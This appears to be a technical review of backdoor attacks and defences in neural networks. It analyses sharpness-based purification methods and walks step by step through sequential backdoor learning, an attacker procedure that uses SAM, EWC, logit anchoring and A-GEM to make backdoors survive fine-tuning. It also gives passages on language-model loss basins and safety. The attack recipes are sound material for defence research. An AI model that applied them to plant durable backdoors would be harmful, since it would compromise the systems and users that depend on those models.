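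In the table, curvature and ASR either both fall or both stay high. This is consistent with the idea that smoothing removes backdoors, but also with a simpler account in which moving the weights far enough lowers both. The results of one test partly support the simpler account. Karim and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer with ordinary gradient descent for 2,500 epochs instead of 100, and the ASR of Blended fell to 7%, although that of BadNets was still 82%. Across 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, NGF lowered the ASR by an average of 95 percentage points, and plain fine-tuning of all layers lowered it by 93. NGF's main benefit was that it reduced clean accuracy by only 3.3 points, compared with 6.0 for plain fine-tuning.

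The NGF paper's result for plain fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with the one from Zhu and colleagues. Both groups fine-tuned the same type of network on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Blended kept an ASR of 88% and the network had a clean accuracy of 92%. In the NGF paper, the ASR was 5% and the accuracy 88%. The larger loss of accuracy suggests that the NGF paper's network moved much further from its starting point.

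### Adding a penalty for sharpness

In a follow-up paper, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, penalised sharpness directly. Recomputing $\lambda_{\max}$ at every step would be too slow, so their method, FIP, uses a substitute. No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so the largest one cannot exceed their sum, the trace of $H$. The trace of $F$ approximates the trace of $H$ and requires only first derivatives. FIP minimises

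$$L_c(\theta) + \eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

where $L_c$ is the loss on clean images, $\bar\theta$ is the set of weights the defender received, and $\bar F$ is the Fisher matrix at those weights. The constants $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two penalties. The second penalty protects clean accuracy by holding the weights that matter for clean images near their old values.

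A faster version breaks each layer's weight matrix into fixed directions and adjustable strengths (its singular values) and trains only the strengths. In one example convolutional layer, this reduces the number of trainable values from 819,200 to 256. Over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, FIP lowered the ASR by an average of 96 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.3. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the drops were 95 and 2.4 points.

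Removing the sharpness penalty made little difference. Averaged over the eight CIFAR-10 attacks in that comparison, the ASR fell from nearly 100% to 1.5% with the penalty and 4.6% without it. Most of the drop came from the clean training, and explicitly searching for flatness added only about three points. The clean training may also have smoothed the network, as plain fine-tuning did in the earlier experiments, so this doesn't rule out a role for flatness.

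The two Karim papers are not independent evidence. For four attacks, the curvature and ASR that Karim and colleagues report for networks cleaned with FIP exactly match the earlier figures for NGF, a different method. Their ASR and accuracy for FT-SAM with 50, 100 and 250 clean images also match the 2023 figures for another defence, adversarial weight masking. Their ranking of FIP above FT-SAM is therefore too unreliable to show which works better.

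They also give a theoretical reason why backdoored networks should be sharp. They consider the loss on both clean and triggered images, all with their true labels. A backdoored network has a high loss on the triggered images because it gives them the attacker's label. The proof assumes that a small change to a few trigger-sensitive weights would make the network ignore the trigger. The loss would then drop abruptly and its gradient would change just as abruptly, which means high curvature. This assumption may fit conventional backdoors well, but an attacker who trains for durability is trying to make it false, so the proof cannot show that durable backdoors must be sharp.

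In one experiment, an attacker who knew about FIP applied the sharpness penalty while training the backdoored network. At the strongest setting, the ASR before any defence was 76% instead of 100%, so smoothing made the backdoor harder to learn. Smoothing in advance also slightly helped the backdoor survive, since the ASR after FIP was 7.0%, compared with 1.9% for an ordinary BadNets network.

### The attackers' claim

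Pham and colleagues are also interested in flatness, but they make the opposite recommendation. In sequential backdoor learning, they use SAM on the mixture of clean and poisoned images, hoping to leave the network in a flat backdoored region that is "hard to escape". Their SAM-trained CIFAR-10 networks learned the backdoor, with an ASR of 100% before any defence.

A flat backdoor loss helps a backdoor survive clean fine-tuning because the weights can move further before the backdoor fails. A small gradient on clean images also helps, because the weights then move less in a given number of steps. Pham and colleagues appeal to both effects, but these are separate, since the first depends on the curvature of the backdoor loss and the second on the slope of the clean loss. Calling a flat region a trap is slightly misleading, because it doesn't hold the weights in place, and clean fine-tuning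 doesn't include the backdoor loss that would push them back.

Other attackers use SAM to help triggers transfer between models, rather than to make backdoors durable. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot see all of the victim's training data and so uses SAM to train a stand-in model on public code. The attacker hopes that a flat minimum reflects general features of code, so that triggers designed on the stand-in will also work on the victim's model.

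### Flat for one loss, sharp for another

Every measurement of flatness belongs to a particular loss, and these papers use several.

| Work | Images in the loss that should be flat | Labels on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM, NGF and FIP | Clean only | None present |
| The theoretical argument for FIP | Clean and triggered | True labels |
| Sequential backdoor learning, first stage | Clean and triggered | The attacker's label |

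Defenders found that the loss of a conventional backdoored network can be sharp on clean data, and smoothing that loss can move the network away from the backdoor. This is consistent with another attacker training a network whose loss is flat on mixed data and whose backdoor may last longer.

The losses can come apart completely. Take one direction in parameter space, with both the clean loss and the backdoor loss at their minimum at $d = 0$. Let the clean loss have a curvature of 0.1 and the backdoor loss a curvature of 10. A defender who measures the clean loss will find a flat minimum, even though a movement of 0.3 adds only 0.0045 to the clean loss and 0.45 to the backdoor loss. If 10% of the training data are poisoned, the mixed loss has a curvature of

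$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.09$$

SAM on mixed data would therefore register only about a tenth of the backdoor's sharpness. At a minimum of both losses, the clean loss can be at most about 1.1 times as sharp as the mixed loss, but the backdoor loss can be up to ten times as sharp. Training for flatness on mostly clean data thus constrains the clean loss much more tightly than the backdoor loss, which is the one the attacker needs to be flat.

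Now suppose the defender's images differ slightly from the attacker's, so that the clean loss has its minimum at $d = 0.3$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers 1% of the remaining distance. After ten steps the weights have moved about 0.03 and the backdoor loss has risen by 0.004. After a thousand steps they have covered almost the whole distance and the backdoor loss has risen by 0.45, so the flat clean loss has delayed the damage but not prevented it.

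If the curvatures are swapped, to 10 for the clean loss and 0.1 for the backdoor, the weights reach 0.3 in a single step. The backdoor loss rises by just 0.0045, however long the defender fine-tunes. Both backdoors would survive a short fine-tuning test, although only the second is durable.

The largest eigenvalue also leaves out direction. The clean loss and the backdoor loss can both have curvatures of 10 and 0.1, but with the axes swapped. Their $\lambda_{\max}$ is then the same, yet clean training can move the weights a long way along the axis where the backdoor is most fragile. An attacker wants to leave no such direction for a defender to find.

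### Rescaling and other objections

A more general objection is that sharpness partly depends on which weights are used to represent a network's function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the curvature without changing the network's output. For example, multiplying the weights going into a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 gives the same output for every input.

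A high $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, cannot on its own prove that a network has a backdoor, because someone who supplies a network could raise it by rescaling the weights without adding one. For example, take a network with two weights, output $w_1 w_2$ and loss $\tfrac12(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. At any minimum, $\lambda_{\max}$ is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. It is 2 when $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and just over 100 when $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, although the output is 1 in both cases.

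One remedy is to measure movements relative to the size of each weight. In the example, the relative version of the largest eigenvalue is 2 for both networks. FT-SAM also measures movements this way, using its matrix $T$. Zhu and colleagues took the idea from an earlier variant of SAM whose designers wanted a measure that rescaling would not change.

The objection is weaker when sharpness is used to predict what fine-tuning will do next, because gradient descent at a fixed learning rate is also sensitive to rescaling. In the example, the same small error at the output changes the product $w_1 w_2$ about fifty times as fast in the rescaled network. Raw sharpness can therefore help predict the next few training steps even if it gives no information about the function the network has learned.

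Curvature on clean data can also fall without affecting the backdoor. If a network correctly classifies all the clean images used in the measurement, multiplying its final scores by a large enough constant brings the probability it assigns to each image's correct class close to 1. The clean loss and its curvature then approach zero, but the highest-scoring class stays the same for every image, triggered or not, so clean accuracy and ASR do not change. A defender who sees $\lambda_{\max}$ fall during fine-tuning therefore cannot conclude that the backdoor is going away.

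Researchers first became interested in flat minima because they seemed to predict good accuracy on new data, but that link has weakened as well. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, found that even sharpness measures adjusted for rescaling did not correlate well with accuracy on new data, and often tracked training choices such as the learning rate instead. In the results from Karim and colleagues, for example, the cleaned networks had a lower $\lambda_{\max}$ than an honest network (about 3 against 20) but also a lower clean accuracy.

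### Loss basins in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, 2025) studied open language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added random noise to the weights and found that scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed beyond it. They call the stable region a basin. Larger models had larger basins, while the scores of a model with 0.5 billion parameters declined gradually as noise increased.

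A few random directions may not represent a space with billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on the safety scores of Qwen2.5-7B. They established with 99% confidence that, at a noise level of 0.01, more than 90% of directions left the score unchanged.

When they instead searched for the most harmful direction, even a short step destroyed all the abilities they tested. The image classifiers have a similar gap between typical and worst directions. The average curvature over random directions equals the trace of $H$ divided by the number of parameters. The BadNets network that Karim and colleagues measured had a trace of 6,626. A network of that type has about 11 million parameters, so its average curvature was roughly 0.0006, about a million times smaller than its $\lambda_{\max}$ of 574.

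How much an ability suffers in fine-tuning evidently depends on the new data as well as on how far the weights move, because the direction they move in is neither random nor the worst possible. Chen and colleagues measured safety along the line between Qwen2.5-7B and an official fine-tuned version, whose training data they assume is similar to the original data. Safety behaved much as it did in random directions. Fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset that differed more from the original data led through a narrower and steeper region. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly destroyed safety but left the other abilities intact.

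Basins also differed in width between abilities. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for basic language ability, but the coding basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was the narrower one. Chen and colleagues also found that training a model to withstand random noise in its weights reduced catastrophic forgetting. Attackers hope to get the same effect from flat minima, but the study looked at benign abilities and did not include backdoors.

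The sharp edges of the basins depend partly on the measure. The benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, and the landscape was smooth when the researchers instead used the probabilities that the model gave to its answers. ASR also counts each input as either a success or a failure, so a backdoor in a language model could weaken steadily during clean training while its ASR stayed near 100%, then fail after the weights moved only a little further. An ASR of 100% after brief fine-tuning would not show how close the backdoor was to failing.

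## Sequential backdoor learning, step by step

Sequential backdoor learning (SBL), which Pham and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, adds a simulated defence to backdoor training. The attacker first trains a network on clean and poisoned images with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, then fine-tunes it on clean images alone, as a cautious user would, while protecting the backdoor. In their talk on the paper, Pham and colleagues describe this second stage as "mimicking the fine-tuning defenses". The victim receives a network that has already gone through one round of clean fine-tuning, and the attacker hopes that another round will change little.

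### The two steps

The attacker divides the training data into a large set $D_0$, which mixes clean and poisoned images, and a smaller set $D_1$ of clean images only. For CIFAR-10, Pham and colleagues put 85% of the training images (42,500) in $D_0$ and 10% (5,000) in $D_1$, and keep the other 5% for the defender. The first step finds

$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta L^{\text{SAM}}(D_0;\theta)$$

where $L^{\text{SAM}}$ is the SAM objective. This step teaches the network both ordinary classification and the backdoor, and SAM lowers the curvature around the result. A follow-up on language models, *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), objects that SAM treats all parameters alike although a backdoor depends on a few sensitive directions, and uses Fisher information to concentrate the flattening there.

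The second step starts from $\theta_0$ and finds

$$\theta_1 = \arg\min_\theta \; L(D_1;\theta) + R(\theta_0,\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. Lowering it removes the slope that later clean fine-tuning would follow. The term $R$ protects the result of the first step by penalising some kinds of departure from $\theta_0$. Pham and colleagues want the network to end up with a low clean loss but "deeper within the backdoor's effective area". They train for 150 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 in the first step and for 100 epochs at 0.001 in the second. The lower rate also helps protect the first step's result by keeping the network close to $\theta_0$.

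An attacker can use the procedure with any trigger planted by poisoning the training data, such as the BadNets square or the one used in Blended.

### A toy model with two weights

A model with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows what the second step can achieve. Suppose the network's output on a clean image is $u + 0.5v$ and should be 1, while its output on a triggered image is $v$ and should also be 1. The losses are

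$$L_c = \tfrac12 (u + 0.5v - 1)^2, \qquad L_b = \tfrac12 \lambda (v-1)^2$$

The clean task uses both weights, and the backdoor uses only $v$. The constant $\lambda$ is the curvature of the backdoor loss. Suppose the first step ends at $u = v = 1$, where the backdoor works perfectly but the clean output is 1.5, which is 0.5 too high.

Ordinary training follows the gradient of the clean loss, which is $(0.5, 0.25)$ at this point. Each step lowers $u$ by twice as much as $v$, until the clean output reaches 1 at $(0.6, 0.8)$, the solution nearest to the starting point. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) use this general property of gradient descent to study linear models with more weights than the data can determine. Each new task moves such a model to the closest point that solves the new task, whether or not that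 point still solves the old one.

In the toy model it does not. The backdoor loss is now

$$\tfrac12\lambda(0.8-1)^2 = 0.02\lambda$$

If $\lambda = 10$, this is 0.2, and a classifier with that loss would still give the attacker's label a probability of 82%. If $\lambda = 100$, the loss is 2 and the probability is 14%, which is why the attacker aims for a flat region in the first step.

The clean task has many other solutions, namely every point on the line $u + 0.5v = 1$. An attacker can choose among them by adding a penalty on changes to $v$:

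$$\tfrac12 (u + 0.5v - 1)^2 + \tfrac12\mu(v-1)^2$$

With a strong penalty (a large $\mu$), nearly all the change is in $u$, and training ends at $(0.5, 1)$. Both losses are then zero, so learning the clean task has not weakened the backdoor. A weak penalty has the same minimum, but the weights first move to somewhere near $(0.6, 0.8)$ and then slowly back along the line to the minimum. An attacker with a limited number of training steps might stop before they reach it.

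If the victim now fine-tunes on the same clean loss, the gradient at $(0.5, 1)$ is zero, so the weights don't move at any learning rate or after any number of steps. In real fine-tuning, random batches and weight decay can move a network even at a minimum, and the victim's images will differ from the attacker's. Suppose the target clean output on the victim's data is 0.9 instead of 1. Fine-tuning from $(0.5, 1)$ then ends at $(0.42, 0.96)$, with a backdoor loss of $0.0008\lambda$. Fine-tuning from $(1, 1)$, without any rehearsal, ends at $(0.52, 0.76)$, with a backdoor loss of $0.0288\lambda$, 36 times as high. The protected rehearsal still helps, but only because the attacker's and victim's clean tasks are similar.

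### The naive version

Pham and colleagues try four versions of the second step. The naive version leaves out $R$ and continues training on $D_1$ at the low learning rate. In the toy model, this takes the weights to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The clean gradient is zero there too, so further training on the same loss does no more harm. But the rehearsal has already done as much harm as the victim's fine-tuning would have. When the victim's target is 0.9, the weights end at $(0.52, 0.76)$, as they would without a rehearsal.

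If naive rehearsal makes a real backdoor more durable, the cause must be something missing from the toy model. It may be the effect of the learning rate. In a linear model, a low rate only slows convergence to the same solution, but a deep network has many separate minima, and a low rate can lead it to a different one.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The attacker in the toy model knows that $v$ carries the backdoor. In a network with 11 million weights, the attacker needs a way to find out which ones matter. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, estimates this from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In SBL the penalty is

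$$R = \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2, \qquad F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

with $F_j$ computed on $D_0$ at $\theta_0$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more. Near a minimum, the Fisher information approximates the second derivative of the loss, so EWC in effect replaces the old task with a quadratic estimate of its loss. For the toy backdoor the estimate is exact. The second derivative is 0 for $u$ and $\lambda$ for $v$, so an EWC penalty computed from triggered images alone would hold $v$ and leave $u$ free.

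The springs must differ in stiffness. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on several versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Equal springs on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the new version. With EWC, it learned the new version and retained the earlier ones. Equal springs also fail in the toy model. If both have a strength of 1, training stops at about $(0.78, 0.89)$, with the clean task only partly learned. The victim fine-tunes without springs, so the weights then move the rest of the way to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

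EWC may give hardly any protection to a backdoor that the network has learned almost perfectly, because it uses squared gradients to measure how important each weight is. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the network gives "aeroplane" a probability of 99% on a triggered frog, and gives "ship" only 60% on a clean picture of a ship. The squared gradients for the labelled class are 0.0001 and 0.16, so, other things being equal, the ship counts 1,600 times as much as the triggered frog in determining which weights EWC protects.

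Liu and Chang (2026) identify this problem in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* and correct it by reversing the sign of the scores when computing each weight's importance. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces it to the common practice of computing $F_j$ from the observed labels, which weights each example by the size of its loss gradient. Dividing out that size raised accuracy on one image benchmark by 2 percentage points over ordinary EWC. Neither paper deals with backdoors, but a backdoor with an ASR of 100% is the kind of well-learned old task they address.

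The effect is milder if the calculation averages over the labels the network predicts, as the definition of Fisher information requires. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several methods of calculating it on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks of two classes each. Final average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with the observed labels and 84.9% with the exact calculation. The best penalty strength also varied between methods, by orders of magnitude on one simpler benchmark. "SBL with EWC" therefore does not fully specify an attack, and a penalty strength that works in one implementation may be useless in another.

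### Logit anchoring

Logits are the scores that a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. Logit anchoring lets the weights move freely as long as these scores stay close to their old values on clean images:

$$R = \sum_i \big(s_i(x;\theta) - s_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $x$ is a clean image. Pham and colleagues omit the square from the formula, presumably by mistake, since without it positive and negative differences would cancel.

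The method comes from work on the opposite problem, adding a backdoor to a finished clean network without changing its answers to ordinary images. A network can keep its overall clean accuracy even if its answers to individual images change, so Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, anchored the scores image by image. They showed that, for small changes, the anchoring term also limits how far the predicted probabilities can shift. They tried EWC for the same purpose, treating the clean task as the old task to protect.

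SBL's anchor applies only to clean images, so it protects the backdoor only indirectly. In the toy model, anchoring pulls the clean output back towards 1.5 while the clean loss pulls it towards 1. Both pulls act on the weights along the same line, so the weights follow the same path as in the naive version but stop sooner. If the pulls are equally strong, the weights stop at $(0.8, 0.9)$, and the victim's fine-tuning then moves them the rest of the way. Anchoring could protect the backdoor better in a deep network, because holding ten scores steady on thousands of images restricts the features that the network computes, and the backdoor may share some of those features.

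### A-GEM

A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, constrains each training step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* as a cheaper form of an earlier method, GEM. The trainer stores some examples from the old task. At every step the trainer computes the gradient $g$ on the new data and a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on a random batch of stored examples. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$, a small step along $-g$ won't raise the old loss, and training proceeds as usual. If the product is negative, A-GEM replaces $g$ with

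$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

This is the closest vector to $g$ that satisfies the constraint. Take $g = (1, -1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0, 1)$. The new task wants to lower the first weight and raise the second, but raising the second would increase the old loss. The dot product is $-1$, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ has length 1, so

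$$\tilde g = (1,-1) + (0,1) = (1, 0)$$

The step still lowers the first weight and now leaves the second alone.

In the toy model, A-GEM with triggered images in the memory allows one step that harms the backdoor. At $(1, 1)$ the backdoor loss is at its minimum, so the reference gradient is zero and A-GEM doesn't restrict the update. With a learning rate of 0.1, $v$ drops to 0.975. The reference gradient is then nonzero, and A-GEM blocks any further fall in $v$, so only $u$ moves. Training ends near $(0.51, 0.98)$ with a backdoor loss of about $0.0003\lambda$. A learning rate ten times lower would make the drop in $v$ ten times smaller and the resulting backdoor loss a hundred times smaller.

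Pham and colleagues store 512 examples from $D_0$ and draw 128 of them at each step. Triggered images in this memory can still block an update, so the second step does not strictly rely on clean data alone. But there may be few of them. If the memory has the same composition as $D_0$, about one image in ten carries the trigger, and A-GEM uses only the average gradient. An update can then damage the backdoor while the average loss on the memory falls. In the toy model with $\lambda = 10$, a memory that is 90% clean would not restrict updates until $v$ had fallen to about 0.83. This figure is pessimistic because the real network has already trained on the stored clean images, and their gradients may be small. EWC has the same problem because it also takes its measurements on $D_0$.

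The table compares the versions in the toy model. The penalties have strength 1, and the EWC and A-GEM rows assume the attacker uses only triggered images to represent the old task.

| Second step | Weights afterwards | Backdoor loss afterwards | Backdoor loss after the victim trains on the same clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.02λ |
| Naive | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.02λ | 0.02λ |
| Equal penalty on both weights | (0.78, 0.89) | 0.006λ | 0.02λ |
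| Logit anchoring | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.005λ | 0.02λ |
| A-GEM, learning rate 0.1 | (0.51, 0.98) | 0.0003λ | 0.0003λ |
| EWC | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 |

In the toy model, anchoring should be no better than doing nothing, but Pham and colleagues found it about as durable as the other versions on real networks. The toy model therefore explains how a protected rehearsal can work, but not why every version does.

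### Conventional training and longer training

The natural comparison is with an attacker who has the same images but uses them all at once. For their baseline, Pham and colleagues merge $D_0$ and $D_1$ and train on the result in a single round. Poisoned images are present throughout, so the network never has to manage without them before its release. If 10% of the images are poisoned, training settles where

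$$0.9\,\nabla L_c + 0.1\,\nabla L_b = 0$$

The two gradients only have to cancel, so they can be nonzero and point in exactly opposite directions. In that case, when the victim fine-tunes on clean data, the poisoned images no longer offset the clean gradient, and the first step raises the backdoor loss. In SBL, the attacker makes this switch to clean data before the victim does. The attacker has the trigger, so they can measure the ASR during the second step and start again with a stronger penalty if the backdoor fades.

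This account has limits. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured angles below 90° in conventionally trained networks, which suggests that training often stops before it reaches such a balance. The two losses also may not conflict. They don't in the toy model, where mixed training alone would reach $(0.5, 1)$ if it ran long enough.

SBL adds 100 epochs, but it also differs from training for longer. Extra epochs on mixed data would keep reinforcing the backdoor without simulating its removal. Extra epochs on clean data at the original learning rate would amount to the fine-tuning defence, and when Pham and colleagues ran the naive second step at 0.01 instead of 0.001, it removed most of the backdoor. The attacker has to train enough to flatten the slope of the clean loss without moving the weights so far that the backdoor is lost.

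SBL simultaneously changes the data order, the optimiser, the learning rate and usually the loss, so a higher ASR than the baseline does not show which changes are responsible. Identifying them requires experiments that remove the changes one at a time.

### Why the attacker needs full control

An attacker who can only poison the data cannot arrange the two stages or choose the optimiser. The protected versions of the second step require even more control, because EWC and anchoring need a saved copy of $\theta_0$ and A-GEM intervenes in every update. Pham and colleagues list the need for full access to training as a limitation, and leave attackers who control only the data to future work.

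Attackers with less control can use other methods when the victim practises continual learning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* describes two. One subtly alters how the victim's software computes the loss, and the other interferes with the training of a single task in a longer sequence. Both kept high success rates across several continual-learning algorithms. These algorithms limit forgetting by preserving a network's old abilities, and they cannot distinguish useful abilities from a backdoor.

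## Tests of sequential backdoor learning on image classifiers

Pham and colleagues tested sequential backdoor learning (SBL) on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes) and ImageNet-10 (10,041 training images from ten ImageNet classes). They used 85% of each dataset for the attacker's first step, 10% for the second and 5% for the defender. The defender therefore had 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, about 1,960 for GTSRB and about 500 for ImageNet-10.

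The attacker used four triggers. BadNets adds a square, Blended adds a faint overlay, and SIG adds wavy stripes. Dynamic uses a separate network to generate a different trigger for every image, and was tested only on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The main experiments used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and a poisoning rate of 10%.

The first two defences were ordinary fine-tuning for 50 epochs, at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01. The third was neural attention distillation (NAD), in which a fine-tuned copy of the network guides the original. The fourth was FT-SAM, which fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.005. Pham and colleagues describe FT-SAM as using plain SAM. They don't mention the scaling by weight size that FT-SAM's designers added because plain SAM worked less well, so their version may be weaker than the original.

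### CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 left the conventionally trained network with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.79%, while the SBL network's ASR stayed at 100%. The table gives the ASR for all four triggers. The SBL rows are for the version that protects the backdoor with elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

| Trigger | Training | No defence | Fine-tuning, 0.005 | Fine-tuning, 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
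|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Conventional | 99.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| BadNets | SBL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | Conventional | 100% | 58.3% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 33.1% |
| Blended | SBL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SIG | Conventional | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| SIG | SBL | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 99.3% |
| Dynamic | Conventional | 100% | 23.6% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 13.8% |
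| Dynamic | SBL | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The other versions of SBL did about as well. Their lowest ASR was 96% on CIFAR-10, for the naive version with SIG, and 98.5% on GTSRB. Most conventional backdoors on GTSRB fell below 10%, although BadNets kept 93% and Blended 53% after fine-tuning at 0.005.

SBL networks also lost less clean accuracy during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 lowered the clean accuracy of the conventional BadNets network by 2.9 percentage points, but lowered that of the SBL network by only 0.4. A defender who can see only clean accuracy would conclude that fine-tuning had gone better on the SBL network, even though it still had its backdoor.

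Pham and colleagues report one figure for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. This makes small differences between the versions of SBL unreliable, though it hardly matters for a gap between 2% and 100%. A few entries look odd. After NAD, the conventional GTSRB network with the Dynamic trigger has 57% clean accuracy, whereas every other conventional network on that dataset stays above 93% after every defence. On ImageNet-10 with Blended, the entries for EWC and logit anchoring after FT-SAM are identical to two decimal places in both accuracy and ASR, which suggests a copying error.

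### ImageNet-10

Results on ImageNet-10 were weaker for the attacker and much worse for the defender. These are the figures for BadNets, again using SBL with EWC:

| Defence | Conventional: clean accuracy | Conventional: ASR | SBL: clean accuracy | SBL: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 99.4% | 89.2% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, 0.005 | 73.3% | 6.7% | 87.1% | 99.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 0.01 | 51.4% | 10.5% | 85.2% | 76.5% |
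| NAD | 41.0% | 5.2% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| FT-SAM | 37.1% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 86.3% |

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 lowered the conventional network's clean accuracy from 89.65% to 51.38%. A real defender would notice the damage and choose gentler settings rather than deploy this network, so its low ASR is not a success for the defence. Pham and colleagues used the same learning rates and numbers of epochs here as on CIFAR-10, although the defender had only a fifth as many images.

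It is fairer to compare networks that ended up with similar accuracy. The conventional network had an accuracy of 73.3% and an ASR of 6.7% after fine-tuning at 0.005, while the SBL network had an accuracy of 73.7% and an ASR of 74.0% after NAD. The comparison is rough because the defences differ, but the SBL backdoor was clearly more durable.

However, the ASR after a defence ranged from 36% to 100% across all triggers, defences and versions of SBL on this dataset. The lowest figure came from the naive version with Blended after FT-SAM. The defences also lowered the SBL networks' clean accuracy by up to 19 points, compared with one point or less on CIFAR-10. The near-perfect CIFAR-10 results may therefore be partly due to how little the defences changed those networks.

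### Which ingredient does the work

Pham and colleagues removed some parts of SBL in turn to find out which ones matter. The table combines their results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where every network had an ASR above 99% before the defence.

| Training | Fine-tuning, 0.005 | Fine-tuning, 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Conventional with SAM | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 100% |
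| Naive second step, no SAM | 93.7% | 23.2% | 42.2% | 2.8% |
| EWC, no SAM | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Logit anchoring, no SAM | 99.6% | 85.7% | 58.4% | 9.3% |
| A-GEM, no SAM | 97.6% | 50.9% | 74.1% | 13.6% |
| Naive second step with SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EWC with SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The backdoor withstood every fine-tuning test only when the second step was combined with SAM. Without SAM, the second step protected the backdoor well against gentle fine-tuning and partially at 0.01, but hardly at all against FT-SAM. Results were similar on GTSRB, where these versions kept an ASR of between 43% and 94% at 0.01 and at most 16.5% under FT-SAM. The network trained with SAM alone lost nearly all of its backdoor to ordinary fine-tuning at 0.01 but kept an ASR of 99.99% under FT-SAM.

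The versions without SAM kept at least 94% under the gentler fine-tuning but at most 14% under FT-SAM. Both fine-tuning methods used the same learning rate, so the difference must come from the optimiser. A likely reason is that the second step reduces the clean gradient only at the network's own weights. FT-SAM measures the gradient a short distance uphill, where it can still be large, and so keeps moving the weights. Pham and colleagues suggest a different but compatible explanation, that ordinary optimisers give the backdoor neurons large weights, which FT-SAM then shrinks.

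Neither fully explains the result for the network trained conventionally with SAM. It lost most of its backdoor to ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005, yet FT-SAM at the same rate barely affected the backdoor. Perhaps the network was already at a minimum of SAM's objective, so FT-SAM changed it little, while ordinary fine-tuning still had a gradient to follow. But this is a single run, and its figures before any defence (a clean accuracy of 90.20% and an ASR of 100%) match those the paper gives elsewhere for a first-step network trained without SAM. The match may be a coincidence or a mislabelled entry, so repeating the run would be valuable.

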